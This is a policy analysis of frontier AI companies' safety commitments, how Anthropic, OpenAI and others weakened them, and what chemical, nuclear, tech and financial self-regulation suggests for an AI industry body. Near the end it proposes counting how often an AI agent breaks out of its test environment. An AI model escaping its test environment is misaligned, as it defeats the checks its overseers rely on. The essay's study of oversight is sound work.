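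The policy's treatment of AI that can do AI research shows the practical effect most clearly. The threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed monitoring of its own AI development and published findings. It says that, acting alone, it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

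Its main reason was a collective action problem, like the earlier example of two companies that both rush. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. But the policy also states that this situation "has not yet arisen".

In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that the federal government had moved slowly and that some of the highest safeguards might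 be impossible for one company. The research institute RAND had found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the highest levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said it had rejected this because it would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Openly changing a promise is better than making it meaningless, and Anthropic changed its promise before reaching the levels it expected to have trouble with. Earlier versions of the policy had also warned that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival took serious risks. Still, other companies and the public have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it starts to look expensive.

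Anthropic kept its protections against chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept the role of Responsible Scaling Officer. The new risk reports make its reasoning easier to criticize, as METR's review in October showed. Checking whether a report came out within six months is also simpler than deciding whether a model has crossed a vaguely defined threshold.

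A reviewer for the AI Safety Index thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". This view has some support, since Anthropic itself says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. Companies that copy each other's promises may also copy the exceptions.

Anthropic then revised the policy four more times by July 8, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It had also made four revisions in the previous 29 months. An audit that compared the company only with its current policy could find perfect compliance after each revision. Also scoring the company against its original promise, and listing every change that weakened it, would be more informative.

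### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version instead requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with a "high" capability, such as giving real help to a novice building a biological weapon. For a "critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

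The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80%. Out of 1,000 such requests, OpenAI's model would answer 10 and the rival's 200. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards so that they stopped only 85%, its model would answer 150 and still be safer than the rival's. The argument for allowing this is that attackers could already use the rival's model, though the rival might fix it, or some attackers might get help only from OpenAI's. If a third company then made the same calculation,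 the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all of them.

OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, but it must announce any change, which would at least let outsiders dispute the decision. As far as the public record shows, it has not yet used the clause. The index's reviewers also objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety.

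OpenAI's stricter requirements apply unless a rival's conduct justifies lowering them, while Anthropic's stricter recommendations bind it only if rivals follow them too. As written, OpenAI's policy is firmer, but either company could rewrite its own again.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has also effectively voided the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel for the institute's index, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the policies, which still require some safeguards. But four of the FMF's six members have weakened their commitments to pause, the promise that would have set them back most in a race.

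By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. Each wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to stop first or defined what would start or end a pause.

### Promises that changed what a company did

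Anthropic's old policy did have some effect. In May 2025 the company introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. It says the policy pushed it to develop them, and that it applied them as a precaution although it wasn't certain the model had crossed the policy's threshold. But eight days before the safeguards took effect, Anthropic revised the policy to reduce the range of insider threats its security had to withstand.

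OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025. It applied its safeguards for "high" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. That same month, Sam Altman postponed the company's open-weight model for more safety tests. OpenAI released it on August 5, less than four weeks after he announced the delay. The framework may not be the only reason for the delay, since OpenAI could never recall the model once it was released and so had good reason to be careful even without a promise.

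The best evidence that a promise matters is a company keeping it even when it visibly loses something by doing so. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But the Future of Life Institute also reports that when journalists asked Dario Amodei about a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained that the use didn't violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. A company can hold to a limit in negotiations and still be unable to check how a customer later uses its system.

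In 2026, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it, according to *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would have waited on its own.

### What departing employees said

Employees can see test results and internal arguments that never reach the public. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to a later issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In the same issue, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was reported as putting the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considering current models low-risk. This was his personal estimate, not the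 company's reply to Coxon.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Robinson's criticism is hard to dismiss because his job meant he knew what went into the reports that outsiders use to judge OpenAI. But in these outlets' coverage, neither man named a specific promise that an auditor could check. OpenAI's reply was equally general, though the company could have listed which releases it had slowed down, for how long and why.

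Current employees could give auditors more specific evidence if they had a safe way to do it. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers found that several companies' treatment of critics didn't match their policies, and singled out Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

### The Dumfries House Principles

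The Dumfries House Principles, the newest set of promises, would be the hardest to score. The Ditchley Foundation developed them in confidential talks after King Charles's meeting with AI leaders in September.

LaCasse described companies as having signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. However, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only contributors, including people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. George Osborne, an OpenAI executive, said the company welcomed the principles, but that statement commits it to very little.

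*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the summit's principles. Under these principles, AI should serve people and the environment, and be safe, honest and transparent by design. The principles treat caution at the frontier as common sense. Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and society should share the benefits and burdens fairly. The principles also include more fulfilling work and wider access to education.

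None of the principles in that summary sets a number or a deadline, or names a person to check it. The September accord at the White House at least required each company to have an outside auditor. The Ditchley Foundation says it wanted to offer values and limits by which people could judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. Companies with very different practices can all agree to such values and limits, which probably helped the talks succeed.

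John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers now had to turn the principles into practice. He wanted it to be clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and he wanted systems to be tested and monitored as they change. Some of this would be easy to check if companies published, for each new model, the name of the executive who approved its release, the date outside testing ended and any safety tests still unfinished.

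## What industry self-regulation did in other fields

Since 1987, US law has required many factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. Researchers could use these reports to check whether chemical companies that promised to pollute less did so, whereas few promises about AI can be tested as clearly.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash compared American trade associations' environmental codes and found that the codes emerged only in industries that people considered untrustworthy or inherently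 unsafe.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices.

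Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not expelled any by the time of the study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much each plant would normally release, given its size and branch of the industry. If they expected 1,000 weighted pounds from a plant and it released 1,300, they counted it as dirtier than its peers.

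The firms that were members in 1990 tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than comparable firms. Dirty companies have the most to gain from an association that makes all its members look alike.

After 1990, members improved more slowly than other firms, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. That test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the program made members clean up faster, though it doesn't firmly establish that the program slowed them down.

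Over the same decade, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but that total alone doesn't show that Responsible Care worked. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

### A better comparison group

The effect of a self-regulation program is hard to measure because companies choose whether to join. If companies with hard-to-clean plants are more likely to join, the program will look less effective than it is.

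In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) separated the effect of Responsible Care from companies' reasons for joining it, partly by looking at each company's other plants. An earlier version of their paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local rules force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the program costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Its Louisiana plant then becomes more likely to join, for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

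The sample covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, plants in the program released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals three to four years of progress.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The method would give a wrong estimate if a cleaner process developed in New Jersey also made it cheaper to clean up the plant in Louisiana. The earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, found no average change in pollution per employee in most of its tests and a rise of 7–9% in some. But neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

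The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that joining Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% from the same baseline. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

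A likely explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbors. An AI forum may likewise do better at preventing theft of its members' models than at reducing the risks the models pose to people who never bought them.

### What outside certification changed

The association's Terry Yosie responded to the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification. From 2005, every member also needed a certificate from an outside auditor.

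Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with helping the program "achieve its promise". Later measurements don't support such a cheerful ending:

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions.
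- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect. But the certificate covered a company's management system, so an auditor could approve a plant that set itself an easy target and reviewed it on schedule. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors measured the pollution itself. The audits in the White House accord are closer to the chemical certification audits than to those in Gujarat.

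### The nuclear institute

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake without serious consequences. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had wanted to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

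The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, partly to make sure such warnings got through. Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it.

INPO also inspects each plant about every two years. A team spends roughly two weeks there, watching people work and questioning managers. Some of the inspectors are experienced staff on loan from other utilities, so they know what a well-run control room looks like. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

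INPO tells the company's chief executive the rating in private, but the chief executives also learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought this peer pressure mattered a great deal. A chief executive could ignore a safety engineer's report more easily than the disapproval of other nuclear utility chiefs.

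A poor rating can also cost a company money, because the utilities' mutual insurer takes INPO ratings into account when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor have to contribute, and the maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others operate.

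INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was necessary. The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticized the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but its managers made few changes. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a scathing letter about the company's management, and its two top executives left in 1988.

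### How good the nuclear evidence is

In 2010, James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s. By 2010 it usually had none. No US power reactor has melted down since 1979, in more than 4,500 reactor-years of operation. That record makes a meltdown rate much above one per 1,500 reactor-years unlikely.

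It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and utilities learned that a plant that rarely shuts down earns more. All the utilities joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no plants outside it for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that self-regulation in concentrated industries usually has this problem. It would also affect an AI body that every frontier developer joined at once.

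INPO also keeps its ratings secret. A public-interest group sued to see reports that INPO had given the NRC voluntarily, but in 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC could withhold them. Secrecy probably helps INPO's inspectors, because a shift supervisor will speak more frankly if the answer won't appear in a newspaper. But outsiders can't check whether INPO rates plants too generously, or whether plants with poor ratings later have more trouble.

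INPO can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up for years while both INPO and the NRC were visiting the plant.

King and Lenox still thought INPO had better prospects than Responsible Care, because INPO had fewer members, government regulation limited competition among them, and the NRC could punish a company that cheated. They concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people who have no stake in the result but can find out what is going on.

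### Two technology forums

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, when European governments were threatening to legislate. The companies run the board, as at the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), but GIFCT also has an advisory committee of outsiders.

Its most useful product is a shared database. When a member finds a terrorist video, it computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and adds it to the database. Other members can then look for matching uploads without sharing the video itself. A match doesn't oblige anyone to act, because each company applies its own rules.

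In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, and it shared hashes of more than 800 edited versions so that other companies could find them.

GIFCT's transparency reports give the size of the database, about 300,000 hashes in 2020, and the kinds of material in it, but they don't let outsiders inspect the material. Human Rights Watch and other groups objected in 2020 that nobody independent could check for mistakes. A wrong entry could cause several platforms to delete a journalist's footage or evidence of a war crime. The database makes it quicker to find copies, but nobody has shown how much terrorism it prevents.

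The companies' cooperation didn't prevent legislation for long. In 2021 the European Union adopted a law that requires platforms to remove terrorist material within an hour of receiving an official order.

GIFCT probably found sharing easier than the FMF will, because a company gives away no commercial secret when it reports a terrorist's video.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and invited universities and advocacy groups to join. Companies and outsiders started with equal numbers of seats on its board, which is far more than the FMF offers outsiders.

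In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI. It wrote that it had not seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes or persuade them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and the partnership wouldn't support one.

Access Now was only one member, and many other non-profits stayed. The partnership has also produced things of public value, including a searchable public database of AI incidents, launched in 2020. Still, equal seats on the board gave outsiders little power over the companies, which didn't have to follow the board's decisions.

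INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, judged that hardly any attempts at self-regulation in technology had succeeded. It called self-regulation "required, but insufficient".

### Steele's argument from financial crises

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, drew a similar conclusion from the history of finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he argued that a self-regulatory organization could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He warned that badly designed rules could entrench the leading companies and enrich their backers at everyone else's expense.

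The history supports him. In the 1930s, Congress left much of the policing of US securities markets to the exchanges and dealers' associations. According to a Cato Institute article of August 2026, experience exposed gaps in their policing, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review their decisions and change their rules. The SEC's added power did not prevent the price-quoting scandal of the 1990s.

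Purely voluntary arrangements have done worse. From 2004 the SEC supervised the largest US investment banks under a program they could leave at any time. In 2008 Bear Stearns had to be rescued and Lehman Brothers collapsed. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the program that year, saying that voluntary regulation does not work.

The way LIBOR, an interest rate used in loans around the world, was set is closer to what an AI forum might do. A British bankers' association calculated the rate from figures that banks submitted about their own borrowing costs. Traders and managers at several banks submitted false figures to make money or to make their bank look healthier. In 2013 Britain put the rate under a public regulator. AI companies that reported their own test results to their own association would face a similar temptation.

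Public regulation is no guarantee either. Several of the lenders that failed in 2008 had full-time government supervisors.

The strongest reply to Steele is that public rules may not come soon. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that Congress is slow and divided, that the Supreme Court has made agency rules easier to challenge, and that the executive branch's AI policy changes with the president. On this view, the industry could set up a body with real audits and penalties now. The government could strengthen it by buying only from companies that meet the body's standards, and Congress could write the arrangement into law later.

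Others distrust the likely alternative, a regulator that the White House controls. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, preferred independent standards and audits. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* proposes a supervised body and answers the worry about capture by noting that technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying. A formal process would at least include the government and outsiders.

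These are good reasons to start before Congress acts, but they don't show that an industry body can work without government backing. The NRC was already licensing reactors when INPO began. Even many supporters of a private body want officials to make the final decisions. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, backed an industry-funded body, with the government deciding which of its standards became binding. Steele's position is close to that, and he would disagree much more with the reported plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) to operate without a supervisor. If SAFA starts without one, its founders could promise in its charter to accept a supervisor as soon as Congress creates one.

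### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Here are the four programs beside the FMF:

| Program | Outside threat | Inspection | Sanction | Disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Public anger and stricter laws | Self-assessment | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Emissions of each plant, by law | More pollution than at comparable plants, but fewer accidents |
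| Responsible Care from 2005 | The same | Outside certifiers | Loss of certificate | The same | No measurable gain from certification |
| INPO | A regulator that can close plants | Team visits about every two years | Peer pressure, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Ratings kept secret | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, for several reasons |
| GIFCT | European legislation | No outside check of the database | Loss of membership | Totals and categories | Faster sharing, effect on terrorism unknown |
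| Partnership on AI | Little direct threat | None | None that binds companies | Guidance and a public incident database | Useful publications, little sign of changed conduct |
| FMF | State laws and federal bills | None announced | Probably expulsion | Guidance, but no figures on members | Unmeasured |

Frontier AI has some of INPO's advantages. There are only about five frontier developers, so they can easily watch each other, and they can afford thorough inspections. Small groups also cooperate more easily because, as King and Lenox explain, one large member may gain enough from the industry's good reputation to pay more than its share.

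An accident at one developer could also hurt the rest, as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear utility. But AI companies compete with each other, while most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, and state regulators generally let them recover the cost of safety work from their customers. A utility lost no business by warning others about a faulty valve. If an AI developer has an accident, some of its customers will move to its rivals.

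Suppose an accident at one of five developers leads to new rules that cost each of them $2 billion. If the developer also loses $4 billion in sales, split evenly among the other four, each rival gains $1 billion but is still $1 billion worse off overall, so it has a reason to help prevent the accident. If the developer instead loses $12 billion in sales, each rival gains $3 billion and ends up $1 billion better off. Common interest is therefore strongest when an accident is bad enough to damage the whole industry, and companies have the least experience preventing accidents of that kind.

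Shared insurance could change this calculation. If each developer had to pay up to $10 billion toward a catastrophe at any other, then cutting a rival's yearly risk of catastrophe by one percentage point could save that developer as much as $100 million a year on average. Each developer would then have good reason to pay for strict inspectors. However, the nuclear industry's shared insurance rests on a federal law, and AI has no equivalent.

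Peer inspection would also be harder to copy in AI. An engineer on loan to INPO who inspects another nuclear plant learns little that could win customers for his employer, but a Google researcher who spent two weeks inside OpenAI might learn how to train a better model. An AI body would need permanent inspectors, or at least a long gap before its inspectors could work for a competitor.

The most serious gap is in measurement. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because the law required every large plant to publish its emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Nuclear plants count emergency shutdowns, which are common enough to show a trend long before a disaster. AI developers could count something similar, such as how often an AI agent breaks out of its test environment per million runs. Trends would be harder to read in AI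 because developers release new models every few months, and a good record with one model is only limited evidence about the next.

The European Commission could play part of the NRC's role as background regulator in Europe. In the United States, the FMF has no government oversight, as Lawfare notes. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, no published safety standard existed that INPO-style inspectors could have used to warn the company in advance.

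Developers could at least avoid INPO's problem of having no comparison group. If a forum introduced a new kind of audit, it could draw lots to decide which companies started in January and which in July, and count the same kinds of safety failures at all of them throughout the year. With six companies the result would be rough, but people outside the forum would have some evidence of whether the audits worked.
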